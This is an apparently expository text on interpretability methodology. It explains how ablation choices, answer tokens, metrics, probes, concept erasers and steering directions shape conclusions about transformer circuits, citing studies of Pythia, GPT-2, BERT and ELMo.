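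The replacement value can also determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a written program rather than trained, so every step was known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge supplies only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the edge, but resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out.

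An earlier study judged three search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three appeared to make mistakes. However, the algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and judged all three against the resampling circuit. All three recovered it perfectly. They conclude that nobody can say which circuit is best for a set of prompts without specifying the ablation and the metric.

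### Reading a head's contribution without ablating it

Researchers can also estimate a head's importance from an ordinary run. Apart from a final normalisation step, the logits are a linear function of the residual stream, which is a sum of the outputs of all the components. *Direct logit attribution* uses this to calculate how much one head adds to a logit difference:

attribution = v · d,

where v is the head's output at the final position and d is the difference between the vectors that turn the residual stream into the two answer tokens' logits. Choosing a new pair of answer tokens changes only d.

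Attribution, like plain probing, changes no activations, so switching from attribution to ablation changes the perturbation, even if the metric is the logit difference both times. Ablating a head also changes the outputs of later components, which attribution can't capture.

The two methods can disagree in either direction. A head may write nothing that favours either answer but supply information that a later head needs. Its attribution is then zero, but ablating it lowers the logit difference. Attribution can also exceed the effect of ablation because of *self-repair*, in which later components partly compensate for a missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate by McGrath and colleagues that self-repair restores about 70% of the lost effect. For example, if a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and later heads add back 1.4 when it is ablated, its attribution is 2.0 but ablation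 lowers the logit difference by only 0.6.

Both numbers are correct. The head contributed 2.0 in the ordinary run, and the model would lose 0.6 without it. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a head normally does little. Researchers can check for self-repair with *path patching*, which replaces only what one chosen component receives from the head. If they replace only the head's direct contribution to the output, the backup heads still receive its normal signal and do not compensate.

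### New answer tokens for the same heads

Attribution and the effect of an ablation both depend explicitly on the choice of answer tokens. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested to what extent a conclusion about a set of heads still holds when only these tokens change.

They gave Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads, prompts containing 200 letters, each B or C, followed by 50 As. In the same prompt, they then asked the model to choose "various" or "successful", neither of which is correct. The readout was the logit of "various" minus the logit of "successful", and the *count effect* was the change in this readout when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They ordered the letters in four ways: Bs first, Cs first, alternating and random.

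They scored each set of heads in two ways, both at the last token position. For *removal*, they set the heads' outputs to zero and calculated

removal = 1 − |count effect after ablation| / |count effect|.

For *recovery*, they replaced the heads' outputs with their average outputs at the other count. They then measured how closely the resulting shift matched the count effect and averaged the scores for the two directions. A score of 1 is perfect on either measure.

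Their search ranks all heads by direct logit attribution, tests the top 192 one at a time, and builds a set from the best 48. It keeps adding the head that most improves the average of removal and recovery until removal reaches 0.85 and recovery 0.70, or until the set has 12 heads. The chosen sets had 1 to 12 heads and removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the count effect. Random heads from the same layers removed 2% to 7%.

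Attribution was a reasonable way to start the search. Over 500 sampled sets per ordering, the correlation between a set's total attribution and the effect of ablating it ranged from 0.841 to 0.923. These correlations don't rule out self-repair. If backup heads replaced exactly 70% of every set's effect, the correlation would be perfect, but total attribution would be more than three times the ablation effect.

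Li and colleagues then measured the count effect with other pairs of answer tokens. For each new pair, they scored the heads already chosen for "various" and "successful" and also ran the search again. The table shows removal and recovery, averaged over orderings and repeated runs. Overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either.

| New answer tokens | Original heads | Reselected heads | Overlap |
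|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 0.772 / 0.810 | 0.812 / 0.846 | 0.61 |
| A / B | 0.704 / 0.741 | 0.861 / 0.884 | 0.39 |
| cat / dog | 0.382 / 0.431 | 0.642 / 0.701 | 0.24 |

In the column for the original heads, only the readout changes, provided the prompt still offered "various" or "successful". These heads carry most of the count effect for yes and no but less than half of it for cat and dog. Reselecting the heads changes the perturbation as well. The high scores in the column for the reselected heads show that the search can find a suitable set for A and B, but they don't show that the original heads matter for A and B.

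The search could choose sets of different sizes, so the gap between the columns is not an exact measure of the benefit of reselection. The original heads may still carry a lot of information about the count despite the low scores for cat and dog, because a head can respond strongly to the number of Bs and write that response in a direction that favours neither "cat" nor "dog".

### The scan of 1,024 conditions

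Li and colleagues made a larger comparison in which they changed only the readout. They chose 256 pairs of tokens at random, kept the prompt and the heads the same, and scored every pair using the logits saved from one set of altered runs. With four orderings, this gave 1,024 conditions, and only 6.0% of them reached both a removal of 0.85 and a recovery of 0.70. The share was 6.4% after excluding 64 conditions in which the count effect was below 0.01, too weak to interpret.

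The thresholds are strict, so the other 94% includes many conditions in which the heads may have had a considerable effect. The original heads' average removal of 0.772 for yes and no would also fail them. In the main experiment, the set of heads for the ordering with Cs first removed only 65.5% of the effect on its own answer tokens, so this ordering may have had little chance of passing with any other tokens. The scan is still strong evidence against describing these as "the heads that respond to the count" without naming the answers. It doesn't measure how often a new search would succeed, because the heads were the same in every condition.

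Li and colleagues also designed a comparison that separates changing the measured tokens from changing the prompt. They planned two new searches for each of the first eight random pairs. In one, the prompt still offers "various" or "successful", and only the tokens in the readout change. In the other, the words offered in the prompt change as well.

| Heads | Words in the prompt | What differs from the original experiment |
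|---|---|---|
| original | original | measured tokens |
| reselected | original | measured tokens and ablated heads |
| reselected | new | measured tokens, ablated heads, input text and inserted averages |

If the prompt asks for "cat" or "dog", the model may compute something different even before anyone ablates a head. The averages used for patching also change, because they come from runs on the new prompt. Comparing the last two rows would therefore show how much the search depends on the question when the measured tokens stay the same. Li and colleagues report no results for these searches, so we don't know how much the poor reuse in the scan depends on measuring words that weren't in the prompt.

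### New positions, replacement values and tasks

Li and colleagues also varied the perturbation while keeping the original heads and answer tokens. Ablating the heads at the positions of the letters instead of at the last position reduced removal to between 0.001 and 0.059. A claim about these heads therefore concerns what they write at the last position.

The replacement value mattered much less. They tried eight combinations of ablation and patching, using zeros, averages, outputs from other prompts, and random values with the same average and variation as real outputs. The lowest removal score was about 0.8 when Bs came first or the letters alternated, 0.71 when the order was random, and 0.52 when Cs came first. These sets kept most of their effect under replacements that the search hadn't used. These results don't show that replacement values generally matter less than answer tokens,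 because the eight combinations were all plausible choices, while the token pairs in the scan were random.

Their last test used ordinary language. Each prompt contained 16 reports about which of two states holds, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other. Both state words appeared equally often, so the model couldn't answer by counting them. The unaltered Pythia-410M was right 77.2% of the time.

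| Eight heads ablated | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Selected on the ordinary-language prompts | 15.2 |
| Selected on the letter prompts with yes / no | 8.2 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.8 |

The heads behind the 8.2-point fall were selected without any ordinary-language prompts. Ablation inserts zeros whatever the prompt, so testing these heads on the new task changes only the readout. Patching would have changed the perturbation too, because the inserted averages would have come from the new prompts. In a test with more states and wordings, ablating heads selected on letter prompts lowered accuracy by 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2.

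Li and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the model weighs evidence the same way on both tasks. Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads may only turn a decision into one of those words. The earlier results don't settle this, because heads chosen for "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the effect on "yes" and "no", so they aren't specific to one pair of words, but they removed much less of the effect on "cat" and "dog". Ablating those heads on the ordinary-language task would help test this. If accuracy still fell by about eight points, a mechanism just for saying "yes" or "no" would be a less likely explanation.

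### When the metric selects the circuit

ACDC, a widely used algorithm for automated circuit discovery, ablates edges one by one and discards each edge whose ablation changes the chosen metric by less than a threshold. Suppose a head raises the logit of every name by the same amount. Ablating it changes the model's output distribution, so a search based on KL divergence may keep it. The logit difference between "John" and "Mary" doesn't change, so a search based on that metric discards it. The two circuits differ because the metrics measure different effects, even though the network and the head's function are the same.

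Li and colleagues measured this feedback by changing the score that guided their search while keeping the candidate heads the same. They then scored every resulting set of heads for both removal and recovery.

| Search maximises | Average number of heads | Removal | Recovery | Overlap with the balanced sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recovery only | 6.25 | 0.725 | 0.895 | 0.65 |
| both equally | 5.75 | 0.836 | 0.868 | 1 |
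| removal only | 5.00 | 0.890 | 0.645 | 0.58 |

Each search did best on the score it maximised. If a paper had reported removal for the removal-only sets and recovery for the recovery-only sets, both results would have been close to 0.9, and a reader might have thought that one set of heads scored high on both measures.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied many more choices at once. He or she searched GPT-2 small for John-and-Mary task circuits under 15,840 combinations of settings, including the ablation method, corrupted prompts, metric and threshold. Mahale then summarised each circuit in a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen circuits had different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers.

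Fixing the metric reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, more than fixing any other single choice did. But the metric also determined whether a circuit passed the threshold, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit. One metric yielded circuits in 3,947 of 3,960 combinations and another in 877. The comparison excluded combinations without a circuit, so part of the metric's apparent influence may come from which circuits remained.

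Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random sets of edges. The searches therefore found something real about the network, but the description still depended heavily on the settings. The combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, while the metric accounted for 0.7%.

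Circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this for a copying task in five Pythia models. Its circuit searches all used the same metric and ablation and varied only how common the prompt tokens were. The edges differed, but in the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

Mahale replies that the circuits in the larger comparison are not interchangeable, because they get different prompts right. The circuits' successes and failures were almost unrelated after correcting for chance agreement. This is good evidence that circuits with middling accuracy are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence for the most accurate ones. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of prompts even if their errors were independent, and the observed agreement was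 92%. Their rare errors fall on different prompts, but this doesn't show whether they reach their correct answers in the same way.

A circuit can also change when the metric stays the same. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), ACDC produced substantially different circuits when the only change was the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces much of the instability in circuit searches to averaging importance scores over a limited number of prompts and then making an all-or-nothing choice about each edge, so a tiny change in a score near the cut-off can add or remove an edge. Before comparing two metrics, researchers should therefore repeat the search several times with the same metric to see how much the circuit varies.

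*CIRCUS* (2026) proposes running the search under many settings and counting how often each edge appears, to separate edges found in nearly every search from those that depend on one choice. The frequencies still depend on which settings researchers include. For example, an edge that appears in every search based on logit difference may be absent from searches based on KL divergence.

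## Changing the probe or the representation in probing studies

Direct logit attribution applies a fixed vector from the model's output layer to the activations of an ordinary run. A probe uses the same activations, but a researcher has to fit it to labelled examples, so she has many more readouts to choose from. She can switch between them without changing the network.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

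Suppose she wants to know whether a layer encodes parts of speech. She runs the network on sentences whose words already have labels such as "noun" and "verb", and saves the layer's activations h at each word. A linear probe gives every label a score,

scores = Ah + b,

and converts the scores to probabilities as a language model does with its logits. Gradient descent adjusts A and b to make the correct labels more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed. She then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences. For a numerical property, such as the nesting depth of brackets, the probe outputs one number and the usual score is R², the share of the property's variance that the predictions explain. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

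Moving the probe to another layer, changing the labels, adding a hidden layer to the probe and training it on more sentences are all readout-only changes, because none of them affects the network's activations. Retraining the network on different data is a perturbation change. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) does this for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. It restricts the training data so that a property such as tense has the same value in every example and can't help with the task. The retrained networks still encoded properties that the task didn't require.

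### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network encodes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. For example, "walk" might always be labelled an adjective. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Their measure, *selectivity*, is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

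They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The network is the same in every row. The probe's large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones, so its slightly higher accuracy is no evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech in a nonlinear way. The choice of score also changes which ELMo layer ranks higher, with layer 1 ahead by 0.6 points on accuracy and layer 2 ahead by 5.4 on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from layer 1, which would raise accuracy on both the real and the random labels.

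*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because a control task gives "love" a single label, whereas the word can be a noun or a verb. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task, which makes it unlike the language task it is meant to match. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A probe can only memorise labels for words that it can tell apart, so success on the control task also depends partly on the representation.

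One alternative, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), is to replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe, which penalises a probe for needing a lot of data or complexity. Another is to keep the labels and randomise the representation. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that this is equivalent, as a control, to randomising the labels, even though random labels change the readout and a random representation changes the perturbation. Probing an untrained network is a different control, because its activations still depend systematically on the input.

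### When a probe fails

A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent. Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, split the average loss of any readout into three parts:

loss = ambiguity in the input + information lost in the representation + mismatch of the readout.

A high loss can come from ambiguity, lost information, or a mismatch between the probe and the representation. In their example, the representation stores the first of two independent, fair bits at position 2 and the second at position 1. A probe that predicts each bit from the activations at the bit's own position does no better than chance, with a loss of 0.69 per bit. A probe that uses both positions recovers both bits perfectly. Nothing was ambiguous or lost, so the mismatch caused all of the first probe's loss, and changing only the readout removed it.

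A probe's success is more informative than its failure. None of the three parts of its loss can be negative, so a loss close to zero on new data shows that the representation has kept almost all the information, though the network may not use it.

### Erasing a concept

To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher can remove that property from the activations and see whether the network's predictions change. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides.

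1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project the activations so that they no longer vary along the directions the probe used.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the final activations to the layer that predicts words, and measure its accuracy.

Removing hundreds of directions may do damage regardless of what those directions encode, so the control removes the same number of random directions. The table shows percentages for BERT's last layer. Before any removal, BERT's word accuracy was about 94%.

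| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

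There is good evidence that the last step uses parts of speech, since erasing the coarse labels lowers accuracy by about 32 points and random removal lowers it by less than 5. Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, but erasing them does not lower accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using them in earlier layers. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the 87-point drop suggests, because erasing them removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy nearly as much.

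Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of erasure. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result for phrase boundaries alone shows that a network can encode a property without using it at the layer tested.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a less destructive eraser of the same name. It relies on a theorem that, for convex losses such as the usual classification loss, a linear classifier can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. LEACE therefore only has to remove the differences between the class averages, which it does with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. With 18 parts of speech, it removed 17 dimensions of BERT's activations, while 20 rounds of the older procedure removed 360.

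The choice of eraser also changed which layer appeared to matter most. When the researchers erased parts of speech from one layer at a time, the older procedure did the most damage at layer 6, and LEACE did the most at layer 11. The concept and the measurement were the same, so the difference comes from the perturbation. Linear probes for parts of speech perform best at layers before 11.

LEACE changes activations little enough that it can be applied at every layer of a language model. Each layer needs its own eraser, fitted after the erasers below it are in place, because erasing at one layer changes the activations of the next. In Pythia-1.4B, erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the loss from 0.70 to 2.25 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces raised it to only 0.72. In Pythia-6.9B, however, the loss rose to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 of a model that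 predicts from token frequencies alone. Losing part-of-speech information can't explain a loss that high, so some of the damage must come from how later layers respond to activations unlike those in training. Replacement values cause the same problem in ordinary ablation.

The theorem also allows some information to remain. Suppose an activation is always 0 for class A, while for class B it is −1 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so the theorem applies and a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. But a random example of B has a lower activation than an example of A 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a pair of examples correctly. A researcher who switches from loss to AUROC after erasure might conclude that the eraser had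 failed, although both metrics are computed on the same activations.

### Refitting a probe after erasure

If a researcher trains a new probe on the erased activations, she has changed both the perturbation and the readout. *LEACE*, for example, trains a classifier to predict people's professions from BERT's representations of their biographies, then erases gender from those representations. The gender gap in the table is the typical difference, across professions, between the shares of women and men whom the classifier identifies correctly.

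| Representation | Classifier | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender erased | original | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender erased | refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasure alone more than halved the gap. Refitting the classifier on the same erased representation then brought most of it back. Someone who saw only the first and last rows would think erasing gender had done little.

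Whether to keep the old probe or refit it depends on the question. Keeping it shows whether the erasure disrupted the directions that probe relied on. Refitting shows what a new probe can still recover, so it is the better test of whether the information is gone. Elazar and colleagues also use refitting in another control, where they give BERT the correct property labels after erasure and retrain its output layer. Word accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7% for fine parts of speech, but only from 7.1% to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the erasure for grammatical relations, the larger of the two, had removed other information as well. Supplying the labels and retraining adds 3 or 4 points even when nothing has been erased, so a small part of each recovery may not come from restoring the erased information.

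### Depth and the stack in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues used both probes and erasure to study how Pythia-1B closes brackets. On strings with two types of bracket, a linear probe at layer 2 predicted nesting depth with an R² of 0.864 before the model was trained. A plausible reason is that untrained attention heads roughly average the earlier tokens, so their output reflects how far opening brackets outnumber closing ones.

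A linear probe could recover depth at that layer before the model was trained, with a score of 0.864. A similar score after training therefore wouldn't show that the model had learned to track depth. Training must have made the distance back to the most recent unmatched bracket easier to recover, because its R² rose from 0.034 to 0.684. But a new probe was fitted at each checkpoint, so the rise doesn't mean that one fixed direction came to represent distance.

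To find out what the model uses, they turned to the *stack*, the list of brackets still open at each point. They fitted a 24-dimensional subspace that encodes which of four bracket types, if any, occupies each position in the list. They then removed this subspace from the outputs of five MLPs and three attention heads in layers 1 to 5, and tested the model on 384 new strings.

| Removed from the early components | Accuracy at closing brackets |
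|---|---|
| nothing | 61.4% |
| stack subspace | 14.8% |
| five random subspaces of the same size | 58.4–62.6% |

The readout is the same in each row, so the drop of 46.6 points comes from the perturbation. This is strong evidence that closing brackets correctly depends on what these components write in the stack subspace. The random subspaces rule out the possibility that removing any 24 dimensions would do the same. But removing them takes out less signal. At layer 5, the fitted stack code accounts for 8.1% of the variance in the residual stream, while a random 24-dimensional subspace would contain about 1.2% on average. Removing other directions with equally large variance would be a stricter control.

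The 0.864 and the 14.8% concern different variables. The probe predicted depth with two bracket types, while the erasure removed the stack's contents with four types. The stack subspace also encodes which positions are occupied, which reveals the depth, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from losing depth and how much from losing the bracket types. Erasing depth and bracket types separately would help.

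Ji and colleagues also checked whether the erasure affected what a probe could decode. They trained probes on the unaltered model to identify the bracket type at each of the lowest four stack positions, then kept the probes fixed. Removing the stack subspace from the five MLPs lowered accuracy for the lowest position from 79.4% to 45.2%, while removing a random subspace lowered it to 79.2%. Because the probes were fixed, only the perturbation changed, but a new probe trained after the erasure might have recovered more.

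Applying the same erasure to other inputs changes only the readout. Accuracy fell from 60.1% to 20.9% on longer artificial strings and from 83.6% to 58.2% on natural text. The subspace therefore matters outside the strings used to fit it. However, the natural text had only 177 closing brackets, and neither test included random subspaces for comparison.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a different result in two-layer transformers trained only on brackets. Probes could partly recover the depth of each bracket and the distances between them. But removing the eight directions that best encoded distance lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. Stopping the model from attending to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 points.

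The model may still use distance despite this result. The probes were applied to the output of the final layer, where attention has already retrieved the matching bracket, so removing distance there probably came too late to matter. When Sharma and colleagues removed the same directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two experiments differ in what they measured (accuracy, then attention) as well as where the directions were removed. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses these directions.

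### Steering along a probe's direction

A researcher can also *steer* the model by adding a direction to the activations instead of removing it. If she takes the direction from a probe, the same vector is part of the readout when she probes and part of the perturbation when she steers, so it may work well for one and badly for the other.

Let activation x be the sum of a concept, which is 0 or 1, and some noise, and let activation y be the same noise alone. The best probe is x − y, because the noise cancels. But the two classes differ on average only in x. Adding 1 to x changes the concept from 0 to 1 and changes nothing else. Steering along the probe's direction raises x but also lowers y, which is unrelated to the concept and may affect other behaviour.

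*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared probing and steering over a continuous range of directions. The range runs from a probe that corrects for the variation within each class, like x − y, to the plain difference between the class averages. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the steering strength so that every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same KL divergence. Otherwise a direction could have seemed better only because it disturbed the model more.

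They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion weights. The best direction for steering was always closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for probing was. This pattern also held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference between averages, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used the same kind of text for probing and steering. They calculated their directions from a formula, so the results may not carry over exactly to probes trained by gradient descent.

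Choosing a better direction doesn't always help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that could predict whether a model's answer would be correct, and seven attempts to find a direction that would make more answers correct. The directions tried included the probe's own weights and the difference between averages. All changed the outputs, but none consistently improved success on new questions. The tests were small, and one had only 12 tasks.

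Some readouts do predict steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures whether the model's own output layer can pick out a concept from the activations at an earlier layer. Over 24 pairs of concepts, this measure, taken in one model, had rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88 with the effect of steering in two other models. The output layer responds only to directions that change the model's predictions, while a trained probe can use any direction that correlates with its labels, so it is unsurprising that the output layer predicts steering better.

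### The objection from flexible mappings

The main weakness of probes is that a powerful enough probe can find almost anything. Interventions are supposed to avoid this weakness, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) argues that it returns when researchers learn which intervention to make. The paper criticizes causal abstraction, a theory that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a foundation for interpretability. According to this theory, a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

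To find the matching part, a researcher trains an invertible *alignment map* that converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which should correspond to the variable. She runs the network on two prompts, swaps those coordinates, converts the result back into activations and lets the run continue. The score is how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap. The map is part of the perturbation because it determines which activations she inserts. But she trains it to raise the score, so the perturbation also depends on the readout.

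Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some alignment map matches the two perfectly. One assumption is that no layer discards information about the input. They then trained maps for the task of working out whether John or Mary receives something, using an algorithm whose one variable records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the match was perfect even in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. A perfect match therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the algorithm.

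Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the map in the theorem's proof relies on perfect knowledge of the network and its activations, which they call a form of extreme overfitting. They also note that the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. These are fair limits on the theorem, but they aren't a reason to dismiss the experiments, in which Sutter and colleagues scored the maps on prompts held out from training.

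A more practical reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once training was complete, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. A useful test should behave this way. But networks seem to encode some features nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss them just as a linear probe could. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

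Researchers can at least measure how much of the score comes from the map by training the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores just as well, the result is not evidence of what training produced. This control has the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's random labels.

The objection has less force against the stack experiment in Pythia-1B. Ji and colleagues fitted their subspace to the activations, not to the effect of removing it, so they couldn't have shaped it to produce the drop in accuracy. They also tested it on new strings and against random subspaces. But they assumed that the stack has a simple additive code, so if removing the subspace had not lowered accuracy, the model might still have tracked brackets in some other form.

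## Planning an experiment that changes both sides

A researcher who erases a concept and then refits the probe has changed both the perturbation and the readout. She can't tell from her first and last results how much each change contributed. To find out, she can test each perturbation with each readout, which gives four results, or *cells*.

1. State the claim.
2. Name the object, such as the weights of one attention head.
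3. Choose two perturbations of that object and two readouts.
4. Run all four combinations.
5. Use the same inputs and random seeds in every cell where possible.
6. Add random controls that match the perturbations.
7. Fix the comparison, including its scale, before looking at the results.

The claim comes first because it determines which perturbations are worth comparing. For example, if the claim is that a head matters, removing only that head can mislead. At step 32,000 of Pythia-1B's 143,000 training steps, Ji and colleagues removed all eight first-layer heads together, which lowered the logit difference between the correct closing bracket and an incorrect one by 2.80. When they removed the heads one at a time, the eight effects added up to only 0.08, so testing only single heads would have missed nearly all of the group's effect. By the end of training, the two figures were much closer,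 at 1.56 for the group and 1.33 for the sum of the single-head effects.

### Reading the four cells

In the one-weight example, the researcher samples weights using either the full loss L or the loss on class A, and scores them using either loss.

| | Score L | Score A | A's score divided by L's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Draw by L** | 0.500 | 0.010 | 1/50 |
| **Draw by A** | 24.8 | 0.495 | 1/50 |

Each row shows the effect of changing the readout, and each column the effect of changing the perturbation. The *interaction* measures how much the readout's effect depends on the perturbation. On the raw scale, it is

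(0.495 − 24.8) − (0.010 − 0.500) = −23.8.

The interaction is exactly zero on the log scale, because changing the readout divides the result by 50 in both rows. The result here is 50 times the curvature of the scored loss times the variance of the draws. The readout determines the curvature and the perturbation determines the variance, so the log of the result is a sum with a separate term for each.

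The raw interaction in this design can never be positive, provided that both runs use the same multiplier and localization, and that the two readouts are the two sampling losses. The reason is that the localization cancels when we divide one density by the other:

log(density by L / density by A) = −nβ(L − A) + constant.

Averaging this over the draws by L gives the KL divergence between the two distributions of weights in one direction. Averaging its negative over the draws by A gives the divergence in the other direction. When we add the two, the constant cancels and leaves

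24.8 + 0.010 − 0.500 − 0.495 = 23.8,

which is minus the interaction. KL divergences can't be negative, so the interaction can't be positive. Its size shows how far apart the two sets of draws are. If an estimate is clearly positive, at least one sampler hasn't reached its target distribution.

How the overall change, from 0.500 to 0.495, divides into a readout part and a perturbation part depends on which one changes first. The readout part is −0.49 if the readout changes first and −24.3 if it changes second. Averaging over both orders gives −12.4 for the readout and +12.4 for the perturbation, which add up correctly but don't match any comparison in the table.

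Ji and colleagues used this kind of averaging with three factors. To find out why the total curvature of a component's loss changes between two checkpoints, they built eight hybrid models. Each hybrid took the component's own weights, the weights before its layer and all the other weights from either the earlier or the later checkpoint. Averaging over every order of switching the three groups attributed 21% of the change to the component's own weights, 35% to the weights before it and 44% to the rest. Changing one group at a time would not have accounted for the whole change, leaving a mismatch equal to 38% of the total they attributed. The hybrids also combine weights from different checkpoints, and their loss could differ from a real checkpoint's by up to 0.2.

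### Choosing the scale

With several coupled weights, the interaction need not vanish on the log scale. Consider a model with two weights, u and v, and two equally common classes:

- the loss on A is 25u² + 25v² − 49uv
- the loss on B is 25u² + 25v² + 49uv
- the full loss L is their mean, 25u² + 25v².

With the same multiplier of 100 and localization strength of 1 as before, the cells are as follows.

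| | Score L | Score A |
|---|---|---|
| **Draw by L** | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| **Draw by A** | 25.0 | 0.995 |

Drawing by L moves u and v independently, so uv averages to zero and the two scores are equal. Drawing by A tends to move u and v in the same direction because that hardly raises the loss on A. Moving them together does raise L a great deal, however. Changing the readout therefore makes no difference in the first row but a twenty-fivefold difference in the second. Re-scoring only the draws made by L would not reveal this.

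For quadratic losses, the result is a sum over all pairs of weights, including each weight paired with itself. Each term multiplies a curvature, which depends on the readout, by a covariance, which depends on the perturbation. Unlike the single product for one weight, this sum generally doesn't split into one factor for the readout and another for the perturbation.

The scale matters in ablation too. Ji and colleagues replaced the outputs of the eight first-layer heads with zeros or with their average outputs at each position. The table shows how much the logit difference fell, with the fall as a share of the unaltered model's logit difference in brackets.

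| | Artificial bracket strings | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| **Insert zeros** | 1.78 (50%) | 2.28 (17%) |
| **Insert averages** | 0.14 (4%) | 1.69 (13%) |

Inserting zeros does more damage on natural text in absolute terms, but much less as a share of the unaltered model's logit difference, which is 13.16 on natural text and only 3.56 on the artificial strings. A researcher who chose the scale after seeing these numbers could support either conclusion. The second row also doesn't isolate the change in readout, because the inserted averages come from whichever text is being tested.

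The raw scale suits a claim about the amount of damage. The log scale suits a claim about ratios, but it requires every cell to be positive. If one readout is higher than the other under the first perturbation but lower under the second, applying the same increasing function to all four cells can't remove the interaction.

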